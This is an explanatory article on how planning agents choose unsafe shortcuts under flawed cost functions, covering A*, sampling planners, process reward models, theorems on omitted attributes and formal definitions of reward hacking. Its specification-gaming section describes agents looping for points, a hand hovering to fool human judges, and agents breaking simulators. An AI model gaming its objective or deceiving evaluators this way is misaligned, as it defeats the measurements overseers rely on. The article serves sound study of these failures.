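# How planning agents exploit flawed cost heuristics and take unsafe shortcuts

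## What does a planning agent minimise?

A planning agent is a computer program, sometimes one that controls a robot or a car, that compares possible courses of action before it takes any of them. Satellite-navigation systems, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and some systems built on language models all plan in this sense. The agent's planner generates candidate plans, gives each a number called its cost, and picks the plan with the lowest cost. The cost stands in for whatever the designers want less of, such as distance, delay, fuel use or damage, and it is nearly always an approximation. If the approximation leaves out a danger or gives it too little weight, a plan that accepts the danger can have a lower cost than one that avoids it. An unsafe shortcut is a dangerous plan that the agent picks because this flawed estimate gives it the lowest cost.

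*Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* defines a state as all the information an agent needs to predict the effects of an action and to tell whether it has reached its goal. For a delivery robot, that might mean its position and battery charge. If the robot's wheels slip on wet floors, the state should also include whether the floor is wet. A designer who leaves this out ensures, perhaps without noticing, that crossing a wet floor never adds extra cost to a plan. An action moves the agent from one state to another. A plan is a sequence of actions the agent intends to carry out, and a goal is a condition that some states meet and others don't. In the simplest case, the cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions.

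Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, uses rewards where planning uses costs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the two differ only by a factor of −1. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, then the cost of that step is −R(s, a, s′). The rewards along a path add up to its return, so the path with the highest return also has the lowest cost. For example, giving a car a reward of −1 for every minute on the road is equivalent to assigning it a cost of 1 per minute. Much of the evidence about badly designed objectives comes from reinforcement learning, and this equivalence lets us apply it to planners. Knox and colleagues also point out that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the metric it optimises.

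### Where approximation enters

A planner that minimises only the length of a robot's path ignores what the robot passes on the way. *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning* (Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian, 2025) tests route planning on a simulated construction site. A planner that minimised length alone produced a path 65.25 units long that came within 0.50 units of an obstacle. A second planner minimised distance plus a weight times danger, where danger rises near obstacles and a language model rates how hazardous each kind of obstacle is. When the prompt described the site as very busy, the path grew to 88.14 units and its smallest clearance to 7.50. When the prompt described the same site as very empty, the path was 71.01 units long and its smallest clearance was 4.30. The obstacles were in the same places both times and only the language model's ratings had changed,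 so the second planner was still relying on a guess about danger, though this was more useful than leaving danger out.

Planners compare unfinished plans, so they also have to estimate the remaining cost of getting from a given state to the goal. A search heuristic, written h, provides this estimate. Designers can write h by hand, as with the straight-line distance to a destination, or train it. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes a proposed agent with a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", which covers basic needs such as avoiding pain, and a trainable "critic", which predicts future intrinsic cost.

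The same design contains a world model, a learned predictor of what the agent's actions will lead to, which is another source of error. A route planner with an accurate road map hardly needs one, but a robot arm that works from camera images does. The arm has to feed each prediction back into the model to make the next, so small errors grow with the length of the plan.

Finally, some planners use a learned scorer, a model trained on examples to assign a number to a plan, a predicted outcome or a partial answer. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) trains a scorer on pairs of observations and task scores before deployment and then freezes it, while the predictor keeps learning from new experience. That experience can correct the planner's forecasts but not its scorer. If the scorer overrates some kind of outcome, better forecasts will help the planner reach it.

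### Three planners

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* (pronounced "A star"), which remains the standard example of a planner that searches a map. The map is a graph: nodes stand for states, and arcs between them stand for actions, each with a cost. A* ranks every node n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route to n found so far and h(n) is the estimate of what remains. It then runs as follows.

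1. Mark the start node "open" and compute its f.
2. Pick the open node with the smallest f.
3. If that node is a goal, stop and trace the route back to the start.
4. Otherwise close the node, compute f for each node one step further on, and mark those nodes open. Reopen a closed node if a cheaper route to it has turned up. Go back to step 2.

In a small example from Hart and colleagues, one arc leads from the start to node 1 at a cost of 3 and another leads to node 2 at a cost of 7. A* expands node 1 and finds an arc to node 2 costing 3 and an arc to a new node 3 costing 2. So g for node 3 is 5, and g for node 2 drops from 7 to 6 because the path through node 1 costs less than the direct arc. Their example stops there, but suppose that h is 4 at node 2 and 6 at node 3. Then f is 10 for node 2 and 11 for node 3, so A* expands node 2 next even though node 3 costs less to reach. If h never exceeds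 the true remaining cost, A* is "admissible", meaning that it always returns a path with the lowest total arc cost in the graph, regardless of what the arc costs leave out.

A* suits problems with a limited number of possible next steps. A robot's motors can take any value in a range, so planners for such machines often sample action sequences instead, commonly with the cross-entropy method. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes how to use this method to plan from camera images. An encoder first turns the current image and an image of the goal into lists of numbers. The planner then draws 300 random action sequences from a bell curve centred on zero. For each sequence, the world model predicts the list of numbers that would describe the final state, and the cost is the squared distance between that prediction and the goal's list. The planner computes the mean and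 spread of the 30 lowest-cost sequences and draws 300 new sequences from a bell curve with that mean and spread. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, this repeats for up to 30 rounds, so the planner evaluates up to 9,000 sequences before the agent moves. The mean of the final bell curve is the plan. The method doesn't guarantee the best available plan, and it gets harder to apply as the number of possible actions grows.

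The agent then acts, takes a new image and plans again, a process engineers call model predictive control. How long it acts between plans varies. Maes and colleagues had the agent carry out its whole plan, 25 time steps, before replanning. The planner in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) also samples 300 sequences, but it keeps 10, runs 15 rounds and carries out only the first action before replanning. Frequent replanning limits the damage from bad predictions, because a new image replaces the predicted one. It doesn't fix a bad cost formula, because every new plan is scored with the same formula. The formula in *LeWorldModel* uses only the final predicted state, so two plans that end in the same state have the same cost, even if one causes damage along the way that isn't visible at the end.

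When a language model plans, the state is a problem together with a partly written solution, and an action is to write the next step of reasoning, perhaps a paragraph. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of beam search that keeps k partial solutions at a time. The language model writes k possible continuations for each, a scorer rates all k² candidates, and the best k survive to the next round. With k = 4, the scorer picks 4 out of 16. The number of continuations can differ from the number of solutions kept. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes tests that keep 4 partial solutions and expand each into 4, 8 or 12 continuations, giving the scorer up to 48 candidates to rank. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) uses a procedure that adds up the scores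 from each step and chooses the completed solution with the highest total, whereas Dalal and colleagues ranked candidates on the latest step's score alone. Higher scores are better, so the cost is the score with its sign reversed. A* can return to a node it passed over earlier, but beam search discards rejected candidates, so it cannot recover a sound line of reasoning that scores badly at one step.

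The scorer in these systems is usually a process reward model, which takes the problem and the solution so far and returns a rating after every step, typically a number between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with an outcome reward model, which rates only the final answer. Process reward models are trained on solutions with a label on each step. People wrote the labels for PRM800K, the best-known early dataset, while later projects generate them automatically, for example with formal proof tools or by searching for the first wrong step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the name both for models that estimate whether the latest step is correct and for models that estimate how likely the partial solution is to end in a correct answer. The second kind serves much the same purpose as h in A*.

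### Planning is not the same as training

A process reward model can also supply the reward during training, and a flaw in it then affects the agent's behaviour in a different way. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in its reward by trial and error only if it encounters the flaw during training and collects the undeserved reward often enough to reinforce the behaviour. After training, the policy can run without the reward model.

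A planner compares plans afresh at each decision. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this decision-time planning, in contrast to background planning, in which an agent uses a model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. A decision-time planner can find and take a route whose assigned cost is too low the first time one appears, without any earlier success. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies one of the simplest cases, in which a system draws n answers from a language model and returns the one that a scorer rates highest. The language model does not change, but as n grows, the returned answer becomes more likely to have a score that greatly overstates its quality.

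When an engineer corrects a flawed cost, the planner's next plan reflects the change, whereas a trained policy keeps its learned behaviour until someone retrains it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that policies trained on imagined experience can carry the world model's biases even if they never use the model after deployment. Many systems combine planning with trained components. A planner that uses a trained critic inherits any errors from the critic's training, and then searches for plans that the critic scores highly.

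### Predicted, realised and intended cost

Suppose a warehouse robot pays 1 for every metre it travels. One plan goes 20 metres down an aisle where people work, and another goes 30 metres around it. The robot picks the aisle, at a predicted cost of 20. Its wheels slip a little and it ends up travelling 22 metres, so the realised cost, the same formula applied to what happened, is 22. On the way it passes a hand's breadth from a worker. Had the designers been able to state everything they care about, they would have charged, say, 50 for that, which puts the intended cost at 72. The total error then splits in two:

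intended − predicted = (realised − predicted) + (intended − realised)

or 52 = 2 + 50. Bad prediction accounts for the 2, and a bad cost formula accounts for the 50. By the designers' own lights the long way round, at 30, was much the better plan.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measures the prediction part directly as the model-simulator gap, which is the distance to the goal in a simulator minus the distance that the world model predicted. The paper compares two planners in a maze, using 50 test trajectories that were not in the training data. A gradient-based planner starts from a random plan and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost. It reduced the predicted distance, but the distance in the simulator did not fall with it, and the gap widened as the optimisation went on. The other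 planner, the cross-entropy method, showed practically no gap. Choosing a plan because the model mispredicts its result in the plan's favour is known as model exploitation, and in this maze it depended on how the planner searched as well as on how good the model was. The paper offers two hypotheses about the cause. Gradient steps may easily lead to states unlike the training data, or the optimisation may be unstable and settle on poor plans where the model's error happens to be large. Retraining the world model on corrected versions of the gradient-based planner's own trajectories was meant to address the first cause, but it did not improve that planner's performance. Results from one maze are also weak evidence that the cross-entropy method can be trusted everywhere.

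The other part is harder to measure. An agent can compare its forecasts with events after every trip, with no human help, but it has no second formula against which to check its cost formula. Khalaf and colleagues make the same distinction for language models, between a proxy reward that a computer can calculate and a true reward that is usually hidden. As Wang and colleagues put it, a well-calibrated predictor does not correct a misspecified cost. For example, on a correct map, the length-minimising path across the construction site has predicted and realised lengths of 65.25 units, but it still passes half a unit from an obstacle.

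## How can a dangerous plan come out as the cheapest?

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across an office building. It can go down a corridor, which takes 10 seconds and carries a 2% chance of hitting someone, or take a 14-second detour on which it meets nobody. Its planner computes

cost = seconds + C × chance of a collision,

where C is the penalty for a collision, measured in seconds. The corridor costs 10 + 0.02C and the detour costs 14, so the two tie when C is 200. Below this break-even penalty the robot takes the corridor.

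Suppose the designers think a collision is as bad as 500 seconds of delay. The intended cost of the corridor is then 20, and the robot should take the detour. It may still take the corridor for at least five reasons. The cost formula may leave collisions out, or its penalty for them may be too small. The planner may underestimate the chance of a collision. The formula may penalize danger only above some threshold, or the danger may lie further ahead than the planner searches.

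### A missing hazard or a small penalty

If the formula counts only seconds, the robot chooses the corridor, which takes 10 seconds, over the detour, which takes 14. Adding a collision penalty of 100 doesn't change its choice, because the corridor's total rises only to 12. The robot still takes the corridor when the penalty is 199, but just above 200 it switches to the detour on every trip. So nobody can tell from watching the robot whether its designers forgot about collisions or set the penalty at 199. Some published rewards for self-driving cars penalise collisions so lightly that they favour a crash.

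The break-even penalty also depends on the alternatives. If building work lengthens the detour to 30 seconds, the planner will choose the corridor for any C below 1,000. Designers should accept that result if they really think a collision is as bad as a 500-second delay, but it will surprise those who chose 500 because it kept the robot out of the corridor.

People often choose these numbers by trial and error. *EmoBipedNav* (2025), a project on two-legged robots that walk among pedestrians, subtracts 0.1 from the reward when the robot enters someone's discomfort zone. Larger penalties, such as 0.6, led to fewer intrusions but longer trips, so the researchers tuned the reward by hand and settled on a compromise they call suboptimal. To keep the robot from becoming too cautious, they also subtract the 0.1 only once per step, so entering several people's zones at once carries the same penalty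 as entering one.

### An underestimated chance

If C is 500, as the designers intend, but the planner estimates the chance of a collision at 0.5% instead of 2%, the corridor's predicted cost is 10 + 0.005 × 500 = 12.5, which is again the lowest. With this penalty, any estimate below 0.8% has the same effect.

This time the prediction is at fault and the cost formula is sound, so better cameras might be enough to correct it.

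A planner can easily underestimate the risk of a collision because collisions are rare. If a robot has a 2% chance of hitting someone on each trip, it has about a 36% chance of making 50 trips without hitting anyone, and a planner that learned only from those trips might estimate the risk as zero. Wang and colleagues warn that evidence that confidence is accurate on average doesn't show that it is accurate for rare hazards. Comparing many routes makes the problem worse, because the planner tends to pick the ones whose risk it has underestimated.

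### A charge that stops at a threshold

To make up for the low estimate, the designers add 5 to the cost of any route that passes within 0.5 metres of a person. The route down the middle of the corridor passes someone at 0.4 metres, so it now costs 17.5, more than the detour. But a route slightly nearer the wall passes the person at 0.51 metres, avoids the penalty and costs only 12.5, so the planner chooses it. The extra 11 centimetres do little to reduce the risk if the main danger is that somebody steps sideways without looking.

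Researchers who train robots to move through crowds often use charges of this kind. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a typical formula, in which d is the distance to a person in metres:

- −0.25 if d is below 0.01, which counts as a collision;
- −0.1 + d/2 if d is between 0.01 and 0.2;
- otherwise 1 for reaching the goal, and 0 for everything else.

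Passing someone at 21 centimetres therefore scores the same as passing at 5 metres. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes a reward with the same −0.25 and the same 0.2-metre limit. It also measures discomfort by counting every case in which a robot comes within 0.5 metres of a human without colliding. A robot that passes between 0.2 and 0.5 metres from someone causes discomfort by that measure but loses no reward for it.

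Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested a threshold set at the obstacle's surface. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target near two pillars, with a cost for each step and a penalty for touching a pillar. It learned by reinforcement learning, without information about the pillars' size or their small random movements. A contact penalty is zero until the arm touches the pillar, so the lowest-cost path should skim the pillar, or cut through it wherever that costs less than going round. The trained arm kept a minimum clearance of only 9.6 mm. When Hao widened the pillars from the 30 mm radius used in training to 55 mm, the arm reached its target without a collision in fewer than 10% of trials.

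Hao then added a penalty that starts 80 mm from the pillar and grows with the square of the intrusion. The clearance rose to 47.9 mm and the rate of safe success stayed above 88% at every radius tested, but the path was about 19% longer. The arm still went well inside the 80 mm zone, because the penalty is very small in the outer part of the zone. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger, without the new term, produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs, because a larger penalty for contact still adds no penalty for passing close. This was a trained policy in one simulated task, but the argument about the lowest-cost path applies equally to a planner that minimises the same total cost.

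A smoother penalty can also leave a gap. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) surrounds each person with a cost that fades gradually over several metres. In simulated crowds, this improved measures of how comfortably the robot passed people and remained competitive with other rewards on navigation. However, the reward penalises the change in this cost from one moment to the next, so the robot regains when leaving a person what it lost when approaching. This can help a policy learn, but for a planner that simply adds up the penalties along a whole route, they cancel if the cost is the same at the start and the end. Such a planner would need to penalise the cost itself at each moment.

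### Danger beyond the horizon

Planners that predict motion in detail often do so only a few seconds ahead, a span called the planning horizon. Suppose the delivery robot has the right penalty (500), the right chance (2%) and a 5-second horizon. It estimates the cost beyond the horizon from the remaining distance, assuming normal speed. All the danger comes from a blind doorway 9 seconds into the corridor.

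At the start, the doorway is beyond the horizon, so the corridor's predicted cost is 10 and the robot goes in. It keeps replanning, and after 4 seconds the doorway comes within the horizon. Carrying on now costs 6 seconds plus 10 for the risk, or 16. Going back and taking the detour costs 4 + 14 = 18. The robot carries on, which is now the lower-cost choice even by the designers' own standards. The mistake was entering the corridor, because the whole trip costs 20 and the detour would have cost 14 from the start.

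The robot in this example can turn back, but a faster machine may have no safe option left by the time it detects the danger. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems* (2025) attributes this to the planning horizon, which is typically shorter than the task, so a controller that has an acceptable plan now may not have one later. Engineers call a guarantee that the controller will always have one "recursive feasibility". The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that replanning doesn't automatically provide this guarantee.

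The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the machine can stay safe. *Neural NMPC through Signed Distance Field Encoding for Collision Avoidance* (2025) bases this requirement on braking to a standstill. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), recursive feasibility, meaning that a valid plan now ensures one at the next step, also depends on the prediction model being consistent with the real system and its sensors. Stopping may not be enough when obstacles are moving. The planner in *SANDO* (2026) guarantees that the robot won't collide only until it reaches the stopping point of its current plan, and each successful new plan extends the guarantee.

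A slow delivery robot that can stop anywhere in the corridor would meet the braking requirement and still enter the corridor. The requirement ensures that the robot can stop, but it doesn't make the predicted cost account for the doorway.

### When may saved time pay for risk?

The formula adds seconds to collisions, which are quite different things, and C sets the exchange rate between them. With C at 500, each second saved pays for another 0.2 percentage points of collision risk. The planner in *VIP* (2026) works on the same principle. It minimises

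J = ∫ (time per metre + k × deviation) dl,

where the integral runs along the route, "deviation" measures how far the robot strays from its desired state of motion, and k is a weight that balances speed against safety. A smaller k makes deviation cheaper in terms of time.

Refusing to set a rate by making C infinite doesn't solve the problem. The planner would reject every route with any chance of a collision, so most robots would never leave their docks.

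If a "collision" means that the robot scrapes its own paint on a wall, a penalty of 500 seconds may be sensible, because the owner both gains the time and pays for the paint. The case is different when the robot hits people. Suppose the true chance of a collision in the corridor is 0.7% per trip and the planner knows it. The corridor then has a cost of 13.5, and the planner chooses it. Over 1,000 trips, the robot saves 4,000 seconds, a little over an hour, and hits about seven people. Designers who thought 500 was a generous penalty for one collision may well reject that total, which would mean the penalty was too low from the start. The people in the corridor also bear the risk while someone else gets the parcel sooner, and nobody has asked them whether they accept that trade.

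Adding up costs also assumes that only the average matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint: a budget for the average cost, a limit on the probability of an event, and a rule that every run must obey. A planner can stay within an average budget while allowing a few severe violations. This hardly matters for paintwork, but the average is the wrong thing to control when a single event would be intolerable. The trade is therefore legitimate when the formula counts every harm, the estimates are sound, and those who bear the risk could accept both the worst case and the rate at which the formula trades one cost for another.

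An agent can choose a bad plan even when its objective includes everything people care about, if the objective weighs those things wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. They call an outcome efficient if nothing in it can improve unless something else gets worse. They prove that for any efficient outcome, however little people like it, there is a formula that rewards every attribute but still leads the agent to an outcome people value no more highly. In the restaurant, the efficient outcomes include serving the most meals possible with satisfaction at its lowest. The proof doesn't establish how likely a designer is to end up with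 such a formula.

### What if the cost leaves out something people value?

An attribute omitted from the cost function has an exchange rate of zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied when such an omission must lead to a bad outcome. Their model uses utility, which, like reward, is cost with its sign reversed.

- A state s of the world gives a level to each of L attributes that people value. For the delivery robot these might be speed, pedestrian safety and quiet.
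- The true utility U(s) goes up when any attribute goes up.
- The machine maximises a proxy, which goes up with each of a smaller set of attributes and ignores the others.
- The attributes draw on shared resources. A state is possible only if R(s) ≤ 0, where R also goes up with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. To see why, suppose that speed is in the proxy, safety isn't, and the machine has settled on a state where safety is above its floor. Because R goes up with every attribute, lowering safety slightly frees some resources, which the machine can use to increase speed. This raises the proxy, so the machine had not reached its best state.

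The argument depends on safety and speed using the same resource. In the corridor that resource is time, since each second the robot spends slowing down for people adds a second to the delivery. If they shared no resource, making the plan less safe would not make it faster, and the planner would have no incentive to do so, though it might still do so by accident.

This theorem alone doesn't show that the outcome is bad, because an attribute can be at its floor without much harm. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states with R(s) ≤ 0 and true utility of at least u is compact when the floors are ignored. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction either uses up the resources or pushes utility below u.

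Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every utility level u, every proxy of this kind and every attribute it omits, fully optimising the proxy brings true utility down to u or lower whenever the floor on that attribute is low enough. Since u can be as low as you like, the omission can reduce true utility without limit, whichever search method the machine uses.

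Diminishing returns are the natural way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂R/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much utility one more unit of resource buys when the machine spends it on that attribute. The set is compact if U and R are both sums of separate terms, one per attribute, if each sensitivity never increases and shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, and if the resource needed for one more unit of any attribute never drops below some positive amount. The first second saved may then be worth a little safety. Each further second is worth less, while the planner keeps giving up safety to get it.

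Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others, a total of 14.1. If it started at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, people end up worse off. In the paper's plot, true utility rises at first and then falls, so early results from such a system can look encouraging.

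### When the theorem doesn't apply

The recommender's loss is limited because the floors are at zero. The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) builds an objection on this point in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In his example, people value x + y, the proxy counts only x, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The machine ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for anyone who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a slight gain for anyone who started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether optimising the proxy will do harm. We also need to know how low the floors are and where the world starts.

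Neth also finds the condition too strict because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though optimising a proxy can do damage under such a function too. He proposes a simpler test called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. By the first theorem, a machine that fully optimises the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. For the delivery robot, this means that if a building where robots ignore pedestrians altogether is worse than one with no robots, however fast the parcels arrive, then a planner that minimises time alone will eventually do more harm than good.

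Some omissions are harmless. In another of Neth's examples, people value x + 2y, the proxy counts only y, and x + y can't exceed 5. Each unit of resource adds twice as much utility through y as through x, no matter how much has already gone to y. Putting everything into y is therefore what people would have wanted anyway, provided x has a lower bound. Harm isn't guaranteed here because the compactness condition fails.

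These results also describe the end point of optimisation and don't show how soon things go wrong. A robot choosing between one corridor and one detour optimises far less than that. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most known cases of machines exploiting a faulty objective have been benign, and that designers can typically repair the objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited abilities does valuable work. On this account, an omission from the objective becomes dangerous as the planner gets better at finding and carrying out plans.

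Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss disappears if the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level. But it would then have to avoid changing things that nobody wrote into its objective.

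## Is this specification gaming?

The machines in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems maximise exactly what their designers wrote down, and people can still end up worse off. This is usually called specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their article draws on a list of about 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead.

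The best-known case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players. The agent learned this by trial and error, but a planner maximising the same score could choose the same loop if it searched far enough ahead to predict that the targets would reappear.

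The scoring rule alone doesn't explain the loop. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, point out that the agent would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. Designers therefore have to consider a cost formula together with the environment where the agent will use it.

People often call specification gaming "reward hacking" when the objective is a reward. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some researchers use this term only for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users didn't intend it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward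 gaming, where the agent exploits a badly written reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward.

A planner can also take an unsafe shortcut because it is wrong about what its plan will do. To an observer, this may look just like specification gaming, but it needs a different fix.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a robot carries trays of glasses from a kitchen to a dining room upstairs. Its planner minimizes a penalty of one point per second plus 20 points for each broken glass. The lift takes 60 seconds and the ramp takes 40. The planner predicts no breakages either way, so it picks the ramp. Three businesses buy this robot, and all three soon complain.

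| Place | What happens on the ramp | Predicted cost | Realised cost | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | The robot forces a wheelchair user to back down | 40 | 40 | The cost formula |
| Hotel | The robot moves as predicted, but the shaking breaks three glasses | 40 | 100 | The estimate of breakages |
| Canteen | The ramp is wet, the robot slides, loses 5 seconds and breaks three glasses | 40 | 105 | The world model |

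We can tell these cases apart by carrying out the plan and applying the same cost formula to what happened. At the café, the realised cost is still 40, well below the 60 for the lift, but people object. The robot gamed its objective, which has no term for blocking someone's way. At the hotel and the canteen, the realised cost is far above the predicted cost and also above the cost of the lift, so with a correct estimate the planner would have chosen differently. The comparison with the lift matters because every planner makes some errors, and an error counts as exploited only if it changed the choice.

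To tell the hotel case from the canteen case, engineers have to compare the motion the world model predicted with a recording of the real motion, because the realised cost doesn't distinguish them. The two motions match at the hotel, so the fault lies in the step that converts a predicted motion into a number of broken glasses. They don't match at the canteen, which means the world model mispredicted the motion.

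The café needs a new term in the formula, which better forecasts can't supply. The hotel needs a better estimate of breakages, perhaps from a scorer trained on trays of glasses, and the canteen needs data from wet ramps or a sensor that detects water. Raising the penalty per glass from 20 to 2,000 would help none of them, because the planner predicted that no glasses would break, so the total penalty would still be zero.

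*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) similarly distinguishes between a wrong objective, a right objective that takes too many resources to evaluate often, and a right objective combined with bad beliefs caused by poor data or an inadequate model.

Engineers sometimes blame the world model for failures caused by how plans are scored. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied *LeWorldModel*-style planners that replan before reaching the final state on which their plans were scored. Scoring the state at the moment of replanning fixed the failures on a block-pushing task and a two-room task without a better model. On a more deceptive navigation task, changing the score wasn't enough. The best planner with a single-number cost reached 26.5%, compared with 78.8% to 92.7% for a system that steered by waypoints.

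### Where the test can mislead

Chance can make a correct estimate look wrong. With the right figures, the delivery robot's planner predicts a cost of 20 for the corridor. The realised cost is 10 on about 98 trips in 100 and 510 on the other two, which averages 20 even though no single trip matches the prediction. Engineers therefore need to compare the prediction with the average over many trips, and for rare dangers that may mean waiting for a lot of accidents. A realistic simulator can help, if they have one that doesn't share the world model's mistakes.

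The test also relies on an accurate measurement of what happened. In a grasping experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people watched a simulated hand through one camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The realised reward computed from those judgements would have been high, as expected. The researchers addressed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Reward tampering causes the same problem, because the agent has altered the number the engineers would check.

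The classification of some cases depends on what counts as the cost formula. Suppose nobody at the hotel counts broken glasses and the learned scorer is the only measure of damage. The scorer returns zero again when applied to the recorded motion, so the realised cost is 40 and the hotel case matches the café case. Krakovna and colleagues count an inaccurate reward model as a source of specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and counts it as reward hacking when an agent picks actions only because its critic overestimates their value. Under the test above, that is an exploited error, because the agent will collect less reward than the critic estimated. The hotel should count broken glasses under either classification.

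Simulator bugs are another borderline case. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming because they treat the designers' assumptions about physics as part of the specification. Dharna and colleagues also class such exploits as reward hacking, but they distinguish flawed rewards, which need to be replaced, from flawed environments, which need a bug fix, though they call the boundary fuzzy. They describe agents trained on the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy shields, so the agents let the shields regrow and damaged them again. After the researchers patched this, agents broke the simulator itself.

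Whether a planner's shortcut counts as specification gaming depends on where the plan runs. If the agent only acts inside the simulator, sliding earns all the reward the planner predicted, and the specification is at fault. If engineers use the simulator to plan for a real robot, the slide fails on a real floor, and the gap between predicted and realised cost exposes the bug.

We can check for failures like the café's without repeating the harm. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a bad trajectory, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad part, and scoring both versions. If the robot waits 15 seconds at the foot of the ramp until the wheelchair user has passed, its cost rises from 40 to 55. The formula assigns a higher cost to the better behaviour, so it probably has a loophole.

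### When does a proxy reverse the order of two plans?

All three failures put two plans in the wrong order: the planner ranks the ramp ahead of the lift when it should do the opposite. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a formal definition on reversals of this kind. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for its total under R₂. The two reward functions are hackable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ with

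J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions, normally a true reward and a proxy for it, are unhackable if switching policies to improve the proxy can never make the true reward worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the owner's ranking, so this omission is safe. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe. A proxy that counts every room as 1 works when the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. It fails when the kitchen is worth 3, because it then ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the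 kitchen alone.

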